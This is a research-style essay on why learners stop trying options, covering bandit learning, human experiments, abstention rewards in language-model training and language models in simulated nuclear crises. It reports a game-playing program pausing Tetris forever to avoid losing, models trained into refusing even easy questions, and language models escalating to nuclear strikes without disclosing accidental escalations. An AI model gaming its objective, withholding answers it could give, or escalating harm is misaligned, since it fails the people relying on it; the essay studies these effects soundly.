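Denrell proves the same result for learners that move their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new payoff, as the Q-learner above does. His proof assumes that the learner's initial estimate is exactly right, which is rarely true in practice. For learners that take plain averages, he notes that the bias disappears as the number of samples grows, but the baker's bias remains because she stops collecting samples.

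A Bayesian learner takes the size of its sample into account, but this only partly removes the problem. Denrell assumes that the learner knows the prior, the distribution from which the game's true mean was drawn, and updates its belief by the rules of probability. The average belief across such learners then equals the prior mean, however they choose their sample sizes. But if the prior and the payoffs are normal, and a higher early belief leads to a larger sample, most learners still end up with a belief below the prior mean.

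With the same sampling rule, a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, 53.4% of learners hold beliefs below 0 when the payoff variance is 1, and 57.7% do when it is 5. The average belief can remain at 0 because the pessimists' small samples keep their beliefs moderate, while the optimists, who are fewer, hold beliefs further from 0.

### Experiments with people

Fujikawa repeated an experiment in which participants chose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One always gave 3 points. The other gave 4 points 80% of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 3.2. Participants saw only the points from the button they chose.

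People who judge by a handful of results should prefer the risky button, since it usually gives 4 and the safe one gives 3, while the hot stove effect should lead them to the safe one. In Barron and Erev's original experiment, 48 participants chose the risky button 63% of the time, which suggested that the hot stove effect was weak. Fujikawa's 42 students in Kyoto chose it 48% of the time, and he concluded that the two tendencies were about equally important. Both groups seem to have been less easily deterred than someone following the baker's rule, who would eventually abandon the risky button with probability 3/4 if the safe button's value were 3.

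The students also varied widely around the average. Seven of the 42 pressed the risky button at most seven times in 400 rounds. Three of those seven tried it once, as the hot stove effect would predict if that press paid nothing. But two never tried it, so a bad experience with the button can't explain their choice.

*Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez, 2022) tested the effect of missing information. Its 525 participants made 100 choices between a certain 250 points and a gamble for 500 or nothing. Some saw only the result of their own choice, while others also saw what the other option would have given them. When the chance of winning stayed at 50%, participants gambled 38% of the time if they saw only their own result and 44% if they saw both.

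In another condition, the chance of winning rose steadily from 1% to 100%, so the gamble became the better choice halfway through. In the second half, participants chose it 44% of the time if they saw only the results of their own choices and 52% if they saw the results of both options. When the chance of winning fell instead, they chose the better option in the second half 67% of the time if they saw only their own results and 64% if they saw both. The hot stove effect can't fully explain why people were slow to return to the improving gamble, since many stayed away even when they could see what it paid.

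Biele, Erev and Ert, in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, found evidence against the effect. In their two experiments, the odds of the risky option changed over time, and the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk. People were also more likely to take a risk just after losing a gamble than just after a safe choice. This persistence gives them more results, which can correct a bad first impression.

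The evidence is stronger where people decide whether to trust someone. *Trust as a personal resource*, by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, describes a version of the trust game in which an investor receives $10 and can keep it or send it to a trustee. If the investor sends it, the experimenter turns it into $40, and the trustee either splits this equally or keeps everything. Sending pays off on average if more than half of trustees share. About 75% do, but people underestimate this share by roughly 20% to 30%. If those are percentage points, the typical guess is between 45% and 55%, close to the 50% below which keeping the $10 looks better.

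Investors who keep their money never find out whether the trustee would have shared. In *Why So Cynical?* (2010), Fetchenhauer and Dunning showed participants short videos of other people and asked whether they would trust each person. Some participants never learned what the person had done, some learned only after trusting, and some learned every time. Those who always found out became less cynical than the others. In a later chapter, Fetchenhauer and colleagues report that this group's pessimistic bias disappeared after 56 videos, while the other two groups did not notice that they had been too pessimistic.

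People can also avoid a whole category of things because of a few bad examples. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, used black or white blocks with spots or stripes. Placing a block on a machine earned a reward unless the block had one particular combination of color and pattern, such as white stripes, which brought a loss instead. Leaving a block alone revealed nothing. Adults tended to settle on too simple a rule, for example that all striped blocks were bad, and then avoided the black striped blocks that would have proved them wrong.

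Children aged four to seven tried more blocks than adults and learned the true rule better, even though they also expected unfamiliar blocks to lead to losses. Adults given the kind of evidence that children had gathered learned like children, and vice versa. The difference seems to lie in how willing each group was to risk a loss for information. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, had found that adults kept falling into this trap despite several changes designed to help them escape it.

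Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *Hot Stove Effect*, an overview of this research, cites a study by Dittmar and Duchin, which found that managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less than other managers. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that their caution was a mistake.

### Remedies and what they cost

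The simplest remedy is to keep exploring. Suppose the baker picks at random on 1% of days, so after quitting she still goes to market about once in 200 days. If she quit after one loss, she needs between two and three such visits on average before her record is good enough for her to return, which takes 400 to 600 days. However, she also keeps visiting markets that are bad. At a stall that loses 1 a day on average, this costs her only 0.005 a day, but the same exploration rate would be reckless if a single bad day could ruin her.

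A learner can explore less over time, but if exploration fades too quickly, a mistake can become permanent. If the learner tries a neglected option with probability 1/t in round t, it makes about 14 attempts in the first million rounds and never stops entirely. With probability 1/t², it makes fewer than two attempts on average, however long it continues.

Whether exploration is worthwhile also depends on how many rounds are left. Suppose a learner thinks that a game is worth +1 a round with probability 10% and −1 otherwise, and that ten rounds of play would reveal which. The learner expects to lose 8 over those ten rounds. Afterwards, it gains 0.1 per remaining round on average, so the test is worthwhile only if more than 80 rounds remain after it. With fewer rounds left, the learner should abstain, even though it will sometimes miss a good game.

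Optimistic starting estimates make a learner try an option several times before giving up on it. If the baker starts as though she had already won one day, her total begins at 3 and must fall by 4 before she quits. This lowers the probability of quitting from 54% to x⁴, or about 9%. Two imaginary wins lower it to x⁷, about 1.4%. However, optimism also makes her slower to leave a bad market. At the stall that brings +1 or −3, two imaginary wins keep her there for seven to nine days on average instead of fewer than three. Optimism also doesn't help if she quits a market that is bad now and improves later.

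Slower learning has a similar effect. If the baker commits to ten days before she looks at her average, her chance of ever quitting falls to about 8%, but in the bad market she loses 10 on average over those ten days. As Denrell and March describe the general trade-off, slower or less precise adaptation protects good options from early rejection but also makes learners persist longer with bad ones.

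Finally, the baker could learn from foregone payoffs, as Bladon and Galla's learners do. If another stallholder tells her every evening what she would have earned, her record improves by 1 a day on average even while she stays at home, so a bad start can keep her away only temporarily. This remedy involves no risky visits, but somebody else has to be at the market. In a two-player game, there may be nothing to observe when one player abstains.

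### What Q-learning's guarantee assumes

Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that a single Q-learner's estimates approach the correct values in an unchanging environment with finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards. Their proof assumes that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. A learner that has stopped playing does not do this, so the proof does not rule out the baker's mistake.

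The usual condition on learning rates leads to the same problem. For each action, the rates must add up to infinity, counting only the rounds in which the learner updates that action's estimate. If the rate is 1/n on the nth visit, the rates for a baker who quits after one day add up to only 1, so the theorem does not apply to her.

A learner satisfies the assumption if it explores forever, or if it uses foregone payoffs to update every estimate in every round. Optimistic starting estimates do not satisfy it, because a learner can still stop once its estimates are no longer optimistic. Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't limit how long a correction takes. The grid agents of Zheng and colleagues moved towards abstention for about 10,000 rounds before they turned back to contributing.

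### When two learners misjudge each other

In a game with several players, a learner can be wrong about what another player would do. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced the concept of self-confirming equilibrium for this in 1993. Each player's strategy must be a best reply to that player's beliefs about the others. Those beliefs must agree with everything the player observes, but they may be wrong about situations that never arise. In a Nash equilibrium, each strategy must be a best reply to what the others would actually do.

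Suppose Anna and Ben play the trust game every week and take turns as investor. Each would share as trustee, because they would rather have a clear conscience than the extra $20. But each believes the other would probably keep everything, so both keep their $10 when investing. Neither ever has money to share as trustee, so neither sees anything that contradicts their belief. Each earns $10 every two weeks, when they could each earn $40.

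This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because Anna would gain $10 by sending the money to the real Ben. If both of them would in fact keep the $40, the same behaviour would be a Nash equilibrium. Someone who watched them for years could not tell which case it was, because the cases differ in what each player would do with the $40, and neither ever gets to make that choice.

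Learners can reach this point through bad luck alone. Suppose trustees share three times out of four, regardless of what has happened before, and both players use the baker's rule as investors. Each time an investor sends the money, they end up $10 better or $10 worse off than if they had kept it. The probability x that an investor eventually quits satisfies x = 1/4 + 3x²/4, and is the root below 1, which is 1/3. Both players eventually stop investing in one pair out of nine, and only one does in another four out of nine.

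Fetchenhauer and colleagues suggest that people may see less reason to be trustworthy when others do not trust them. If Ben stops sharing because Anna has stopped investing, her mistaken pessimism about him becomes justified.

The same idea applies to the stamp swap from the optional prisoner's dilemma. With an outside payoff of 2, abstaining was a best reply for Anna only if Ben was at least three times as likely to defect as to cooperate. If she never sees what he would have sent when she calls off a swap, only her belief about him has to meet this condition, so she could keep abstaining even if he were ready to cooperate every time.

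Exploration can correct such a belief in the trust game because the trustee responds to the investor's move. If Anna sends her $10 once by chance, she learns that Ben shares it, which she could not have learned by waiting. In the hunting game, both players choose at the same time. If both normally abstain and each hunts by chance once in 200 rounds, a player who tries hunting finds the other there only once in 200 attempts. Hunting then yields 0.02 on average, compared with 3 for abstaining, and exploring for longer at this rate would not change that.

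## Scoring rules that make doing nothing the best choice

The baker wanted money and gave some up by abandoning a good market, so she was wrong by her own standard. Other agents do nothing because no available action would earn them a higher score, so if the result looks absurd, the problem is the scoring rule.

### The program that paused Tetris

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes software that plays Nintendo Entertainment System games. The software is real, although the paper appeared on 1 April in the proceedings of a joke conference.

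The console has only 2,048 bytes of general memory, and games store facts such as the score and the level number at fixed places in it. Murphy played each game briefly and recorded his button presses. A first program then searched the memory for values, or ordered lists of values, that tended to go up as he played. Raising those values became the objective. A second program played the game using an emulator, a software copy of the console that can save a game and return to that exact moment. It kept 40 candidate sequences of button presses, the longest covering about 13 seconds of play, and tried them out. It then committed to the sixth of a second of button presses that led to the best results, and repeated the process.

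The program was terrible at Tetris and never completed a line. Placing a piece earns a few points, which probably explains why it stacked pieces as fast as it could without fitting them together. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused. Murphy ends the story with the line from *WarGames* that the only winning move is not to play.

The Start button was available because Murphy had used it to get through the menus. He doesn't report what the objective function returned at the moment of the pause, but his account of another game, Bubble Bobble, suggests that a pause looks like modest progress because some values in memory, such as the current position in the music, keep rising while a game is paused. Losing probably resets many of the values that the program was meant to raise.

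In Bubble Bobble the program also paused when all its candidate sequences looked bad. After about a thousand frames (17 seconds), its search found a good one, and it resumed play and killed three monsters. In Tetris, the search found no good continuation. Pausing was the best move the program could find at that point, though a better player would not have ended up in that position.

The program looked ahead in a copy of the game, using an objective fixed in advance. It adjusted how often it tried particular button sequences, but this was not reinforcement learning, because it did not learn to pause from rewards over many games of Tetris.

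### When to say "I don't know"

A language model that answers factual questions can abstain by saying that it doesn't know. Suppose that it receives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −k for a wrong answer. If its answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected score of

$$p - k(1-p) = (1+k)\,p - k,$$

which is positive only when p is above k/(1 + k). Che and colleagues, whose experiments come up below, trace this threshold to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

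| Penalty k | Answer if confidence is above | Expected score at 40% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 | 0.2 |

If abstaining earns a instead of 0, the threshold becomes (a + k)/(1 + k).

Here a single agent repeatedly decides whether to answer, with no strategic opponents. In the hunting game, whether to hunt depended on a partner who was also learning. The correct answer to a question doesn't depend on whether the model stayed silent last time, so there is no equilibrium to look for. The model's accuracy can change during training, though, and this causes most of the problems described below.

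### Does ordinary grading reward guessing?

At k = 0, a model should guess no matter how unsure it is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of language models work this way, and that this helps explain why models keep producing plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. *Nature* published a version in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

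A model first learns from a large body of text, and some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit when it is unsure, but developers want high scores on well-known tests, where a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty.

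Kalai and his co-authors examined ten popular tests of language models. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10 and may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing false statements. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

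The proposed remedy is to add penalties to the existing tests and state them in the instructions. A test might tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. This is the formula above solved for k. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

The survey shows what tests reward, but not how strongly the tests influence the way developers train models. Two training experiments fill part of this gap. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) each trained small open models with a reward that treated abstaining the same as a wrong answer. Abstention fell to practically zero in both, but false answers did not always rise. In *KARL*, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B went from 55.3% wrong answers to 43.7% on a set of factual questions, because training also made it right more often.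 In *TruthRL*, the same model went from 44.5% to 57.2% on a different set when it had no documents to consult. The reward's effect on false answers therefore depends on how much the model learns.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about grading and adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers. Training on their ratings would therefore still favour bluffing even if every test changed its scoring rules. Kalai and his co-authors also concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, because it treats a trivial slip like a dangerous one and leaves out hedged answers and requests for clarification.

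OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, points out that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain. But a model that always abstains also never hallucinates, so a penalty for wrong answers is useful only if the model still gives most of its right answers.

### What happens when abstaining earns a reward

Wei and colleagues trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. They used a common method called GRPO, in which the model generates a group of responses to the same question. Training then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

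They also varied the reward for abstaining. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model could consult retrieved documents. The thresholds follow from the formula above with k = 1.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
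| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstention rises with the confidence threshold, as it should. Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 removes 7.5 percentage points of wrong answers and only 1.1 of right ones. The next increase removes 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6.1 of right ones. About 63% of the answers lost in that step were right, which is below the 75% confidence required to answer, so withholding them was roughly the correct response to the reward. Wei and colleagues nevertheless call this excessive abstention.

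*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

The results were more mixed when the models had no documents. After training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B abstained on about 66% of the CRAG questions, up from 21%, and its correct answers fell from 30.6% to 24.9%. On MuSiQue, a harder question set that Llama had not trained on, Llama abstained three quarters of the time but still gave almost twice as many wrong answers as right ones (16.0% against 8.2%), so it would have scored higher under its own scoring rule by abstaining on every question.

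### Penalties that stop learning too early

With k = 1, a model that is right 40% of the time loses 0.2 per answer on average, so training that doesn't distinguish between questions will push it towards abstaining. With practice it might have reached 60% and gained 0.2 per answer, but once it has stopped answering, it produces no right answers for the training to reinforce.

The estimate of −0.2 can be accurate for the model as it is now, unlike when a model avoids an option by mistake because it lacks evidence. But by doing nothing, the model loses the chance to improve.

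Gao and colleagues tested almost exactly this case. Llama-3.1-8B began by answering 38.7% of the questions in the NaturalQuestions set correctly. KARL, in the last row, is their training method. The scores are averages per question, calculated for this report with k = 1.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −0.17 |
| 1 if right, otherwise 0 | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 0.13 |
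| 1, 0 or −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 0.23 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 0.26 |

After training with the penalty, the model gave fewer right answers than before, although it reached 56.3% when trained without one. The penalized model also abstained more often on tasks unrelated to its training. On a set of difficult reasoning problems, its abstentions rose from 2.1% to 28.1%, and its right answers fell from 64.3% to 53.4%.

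Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap" and attribute it to comparing each response's reward with its group's average. When a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, abstaining scores above that average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. Early in training, most of the groups that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so they trained the model to abstain more. In runs with the smallest batch size tried, 64 questions or responses, the model soon abstained every time. All responses in a group then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

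KARL avoids this problem by at first rewarding only accuracy on half of the data. On the other half, and later on all the data, the reward depends on whether any response in the group is right. If one is, abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer, and if none is, abstaining earns 1. The first stage has to preserve some abstention. When Gao and colleagues used only the accuracy reward in that stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

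Whether Qwen2.5-7B abstained too often depends on the scoring rule. After training with the penalty, it abstained on 83.0% of NaturalQuestions, answered 11.9% correctly and got 5.1% wrong. KARL raised right answers to 26.3%, but it also raised wrong answers to 24.2%. With k = 1, the model that mostly abstained scores 0.07 and the KARL model scores 0.02. Gao and colleagues prefer KARL because they use a different measure of reliability, which gives the KARL model 51.3 points and the other model 26.0.

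Other methods also adjust the reward for abstaining as training proceeds. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gauge the model's confidence from its several responses to a question. Their method did better than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets while keeping the original accuracy. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information. A wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns 1 minus the model's estimated chance of being right before this training began, so the threshold for answering is a 50% chance of being right. The method also adjusts the reward when the model abstains too often or too rarely.

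### Why a model goes silent on easy questions

A model with an average accuracy of 40% may be much more accurate on some questions than on others. If it is always right on 40% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, it should answer the first group and abstain on the others, for an average score of 0.4 per question. The penalty does no harm if the model can learn to distinguish the two groups during training.

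Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show how this can fail. Their paper is the main technical objection to using Kalai's remedy as a training reward. A rational agent would apply the threshold correctly, they agree, but a model that training adjusts in small steps may not. Write A for the probability that the model answers a question and v for the log-odds of answering, ln(A/(1 − A)). In the simplest version of their model, training changes v at the rate

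$$\dot v = A(1-A)\,\bigl[\,p - k(1-p) - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\bigr].$$

The first part of the bracket is the expected score from answering. The last term is an anchor that developers commonly add to keep a model close to its original behaviour. Here v₀ is the original log-odds, and β is the anchor's strength.

The factor A(1 − A) multiplies both the reward for answering and the pull of the anchor. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.01 when it answers once in 100 times. Both therefore shrink toward zero as the model stops answering.

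If every question had its own v, learning with a weak anchor would still end close to the correct threshold. But a language model uses the same parameters for all questions, so a change that stops it answering hard questions can also stop it answering easy ones. Che and colleagues prove that this can happen when answering everything loses points on average. That condition may be common, since they cite a 2025 test with k = 1 on which at least 33 of more than 36 leading public models scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

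To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions for which the condition held. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering 500 other questions, which it could answer well, fell from nearly 1 to below 0.01 in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median stayed at 1, so the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. The average reward alone would not have revealed the problem, because it rises towards 0 as a losing model stops answering.

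A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, also stopped answering within ten steps. After about 6,000 steps it recovered, and its median probability of answering returned to 1. Like the Q-learners on the grid, it had only seemed to settle on abstaining. However, this was a single run, and the smaller model had not recovered after 8,000 steps.

GRPO also divides each response's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that one response in a group of eight is a wrong answer and the other seven are abstentions. The wrong answer is 7k/8 below the average and the standard deviation is √7·k/8, so the wrong answer gets −√7, or about −2.65, whatever k is. A single right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. When answers are rare, every penalty therefore has the same effect as k = 1. A developer who sets k = 4.5 wants the model to answer only when it is more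 than 82% confident, but training pushes it to answer above 50%.

Che and colleagues suggest two reasons why the abstention reward in *TruthRL* did not cause a complete collapse. The division doesn't change the threshold when k = 1, and a model that can consult retrieved documents may not lose points on average by answering everything.

One proposed solution is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. Developers then apply a confidence threshold for answering only when they put the model to use. The training reward still has to be chosen carefully. A standard way to score confidence is 1 − (Y − c)², where c is the reported confidence and Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model is right with probability q and reports q as its confidence, its expected score is 1 − q(1 − q). This is 0.76 at q = 0.4 but 0.91 at q = 0.1, so the model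 could score higher by getting worse at hard questions and reporting lower confidence. Adding a reward of more than 1 for each right answer removes this incentive.

Trained this way, the smaller model would have answered about 80% of questions at the chosen threshold, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. But the researchers used a separate statistical tool to read its confidence from its internal state, and did not test whether the model could state that confidence in words. In the runs that collapsed, the model had to choose between answering and refusing at the start of its response, so it is still unknown whether models that can refuse in their own words would also stop answering.

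## Language models given a way out of a simulated conflict

In the studies in this section, a researcher describes a situation to a language model in a prompt, the model replies with a move, and the next prompt adds what happened. The model was not trained on these games, and its parameters never change as it plays. Unlike a Q-learner, it has no table of estimates, and it starts each new game with no record of the last one.

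A language model can still adapt within a game, because the record of earlier moves is part of the text it responds to, but its first move comes entirely from its general training and the wording of the prompt. If it never backs down, it can't have learned this from bad results, because it never tried backing down. It is like the two students in Fujikawa's experiment who never pressed the risky button.

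### A crisis game with eight ways to give ground

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country, Alpha, had the better nuclear arsenal, and the other, Beta, had the stronger conventional army.

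In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options. The models saw only a verbal description of each option, not the value the program used for it.

| Kind of action | Options | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|
| Giving ground, from symbolic gestures to complete surrender | 8 | −95 to −5 |
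| Returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions | 1 | 0 |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 |
| Nuclear signals and threats, up to one limited strike | 5 | 125 to 450 |
| Larger nuclear strikes and threats against cities | 4 | 575 to 950 |
| All-out nuclear war | 1 | 1000 |

The side with the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright. Otherwise play continued until a deadline or turn 40. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, and did so faster at higher levels. Each action at 125 or above also had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that raised it one to three steps on the ladder.

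### What the models chose

No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, not even a symbolic concession. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but the mildest action they took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which they picked 45 times (6.9% of their choices).

At least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use (450 or higher) in 95% of games, and the level of threats against cities (850) in 76%. The only game that stayed below 450 must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for all 40 turns without either side going further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

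| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against rivals, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against rivals, with deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Reached 450 or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached 850 or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The 95% figure makes nuclear choices seem more common than they were, because it counts every game in which the nuclear threshold was crossed even once. If each of the roughly 31 choices in an average game had an independent 5% chance of being nuclear, 80% of games would include at least one nuclear choice. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post criticising the study, notes that even the most aggressive model chose actions at this level at most 11% of the time.

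The threshold also includes some actions that are not nuclear use. The options at 850 and 950 are threats, though their values are higher than that of a limited strike. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

The forum post's main complaint is about the accidents, which could only make an action more aggressive and occurred in 18 of the 21 games. All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents after GPT-5.2 had chosen actions at 950 and 725. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that the published totals still count both as GPT-5.2's behaviour. An accident could also turn the forward deployment of nuclear weapons, at 175, into a limited strike, at 450. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, and no model told its opponent that an escalation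 was unintended.

Some accounts for general readers differ from the full paper. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports tactical nuclear use in about 75% of games, but that is probably the share of players (32 of 42). It also reports that no model chose all-out war, although Gemini did. Payne's summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), reports that opponents backed down 25% of the time after tactical nuclear use. In the full paper, that figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including mere signals. After actions at 450 or higher, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another.

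### A game in which giving ground cannot win

Under these rules, a side that concedes gains territory only if its opponent concedes even more. Conceding also has no fixed payoff, so unlike calling off the stamp swap, it isn't a way to abstain. Complete surrender ends the game in defeat. Restraint preserves a side's forces and avoids accidents, but territory decides who wins.

Escalation could quickly reverse a losing position. In Claude's game against itself, one side was almost 4 points behind on turn 5. It won on turn 7, when it threatened its opponent's cities and the opponent made a lesser nuclear threat. By Payne's count, every game had a winner, unlike the nuclear scenarios run by the computer in *WarGames*. A Q-learner rewarded for territory would have good reason to abandon all eight concessions too.

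The models did not receive territory as a reward, and Payne notes that the code never states an objective, but the scenario texts come close to stating one. In one, three allies will reconsider their commitments if the leader backs down. In another, whoever holds more territory on turn 15 wins a mining concession and the loser gets nothing. In a third, the leader is told that failing to strike first means certain destruction. All seven scenarios attach a heavy loss to backing down or failing to prevail, and none mentions any benefit of compromise.

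Payne suggests two explanations for the unused concessions. Training may have left the models able to escalate but not to capitulate, or the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The second doesn't require anything unusual about the models, because several briefings say that concessions are ruinous. Claude came close to repeating its instructions when it justified a large nuclear escalation by saying that every rival worldwide would notice if it backed down.

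The leader profiles similarly showed up in play. Beta's profile describes its leader as "known for unpredictable behavior", and Claude, playing Beta, mentioned its reputation for unpredictability on turn 1, before it had done anything.

Payne anticipates the objection that his Cold War setting primed the models. He replies that a familiar setting lets models draw on what they know, that each model played both countries and kept its distinctive style, and that the same profiles produced three very different players. In one game that it went on to win, Claude was told that the side that hesitates faces annihilation, but it opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions because the intelligence about an attack was only moderately reliable.

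These replies show that the prompt did not dictate every move. They are less convincing on the eight unused options, because all three models avoided them under the same rules and the same warnings about backing down, so differences between the models can't explain the avoidance.

Only models played this game, so it offers no direct comparison with people. The closest evidence Payne cites is a 2024 study by Lamparth and others of a crisis scenario between the United States and China, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

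### How a deadline changed GPT-5.2

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained of the three models. Its actions had an average value of 78, compared with 187 for Claude and 183 for Gemini, and it lost all four games against them. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, its average rose to 200, about the same as Claude's. It reached 450 or higher in all eight of these games and won six.

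In the theory of repeated games, restraint can make sense while there is time to recover from a loss or answer an attack, but the last turn leaves no time for either. On the final turn of the mining scenario, GPT-5.2 was behind and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. Half of the games with a deadline ended within two turns of the limit.

GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against rivals but lost all four that had no deadline. If the six wins had fallen at random among the twelve games, this would have happened only 3% of the time. The change in escalation is harder to attribute to chance. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of the six player positions it filled in games without a deadline and in all eight with one. A random distribution would give a split this uneven about 0.3% of the time, although two of the six positions come from the same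 game, which GPT-5.2 played against itself.

Whether the deadline caused the change is less certain, because the two groups of games used different scenarios. The games without a deadline concerned alliances and shifts in power, while those with one included an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. The plot scenario includes the statement that when the alternative is national annihilation, "all options must be considered". Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline the more likely cause.

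The mining scenario supports Payne's view, since GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons there even though the text mentions neither nuclear weapons nor a threat to survival. However, that scenario has a winner-takes-all rule as well as a deadline. Payne also refers to early rounds of the expected-attack scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 de-escalated. Those rounds would be the right comparison, but the nine games he lists without a deadline include only alliance and power-shift scenarios.

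Payne attributes the restraint to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for responses that human raters prefer. This could discourage aggressive answers in general, and an urgent enough situation could then override that effect. Even at its most aggressive, GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, and it described its strikes as limited to military targets. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the cause.

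### Goals, menus and refusals

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) at first got nearly the opposite result. Models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute, and set their own goals. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the two sides again found a way out of the conflict, this time without demonstrations. But when the researchers then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were soon used.

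This suggests that escalation comes from the goal of the game. In an earlier essay, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie attributed it to the models' training text, which they argued contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. Both explanations could be true, since a model might draw on text about coercion only when it has a goal.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their models also wrote their own moves, while Payne's picked from a menu, which could account for part of the difference in results. Payne's list of 30 options always includes nuclear strikes, whereas a model that writes its own move has to come up with them. A list also offers only the compromises its designer included. All eight of Payne's concessions are one-sided, although one, a halt to military activity, comes with a proposal for a ceasefire. League and Dawson propose to settle the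 matter by running one model in one scenario a few hundred times, changing the goals and the form of the moves separately.

Other experiments have had trouble separating such causes. In its escalation scenarios, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds sentences that describe a threat as existential or highlight a particular type of nuclear weapon. The existential wording never appears alone, so its separate effect is unknown.

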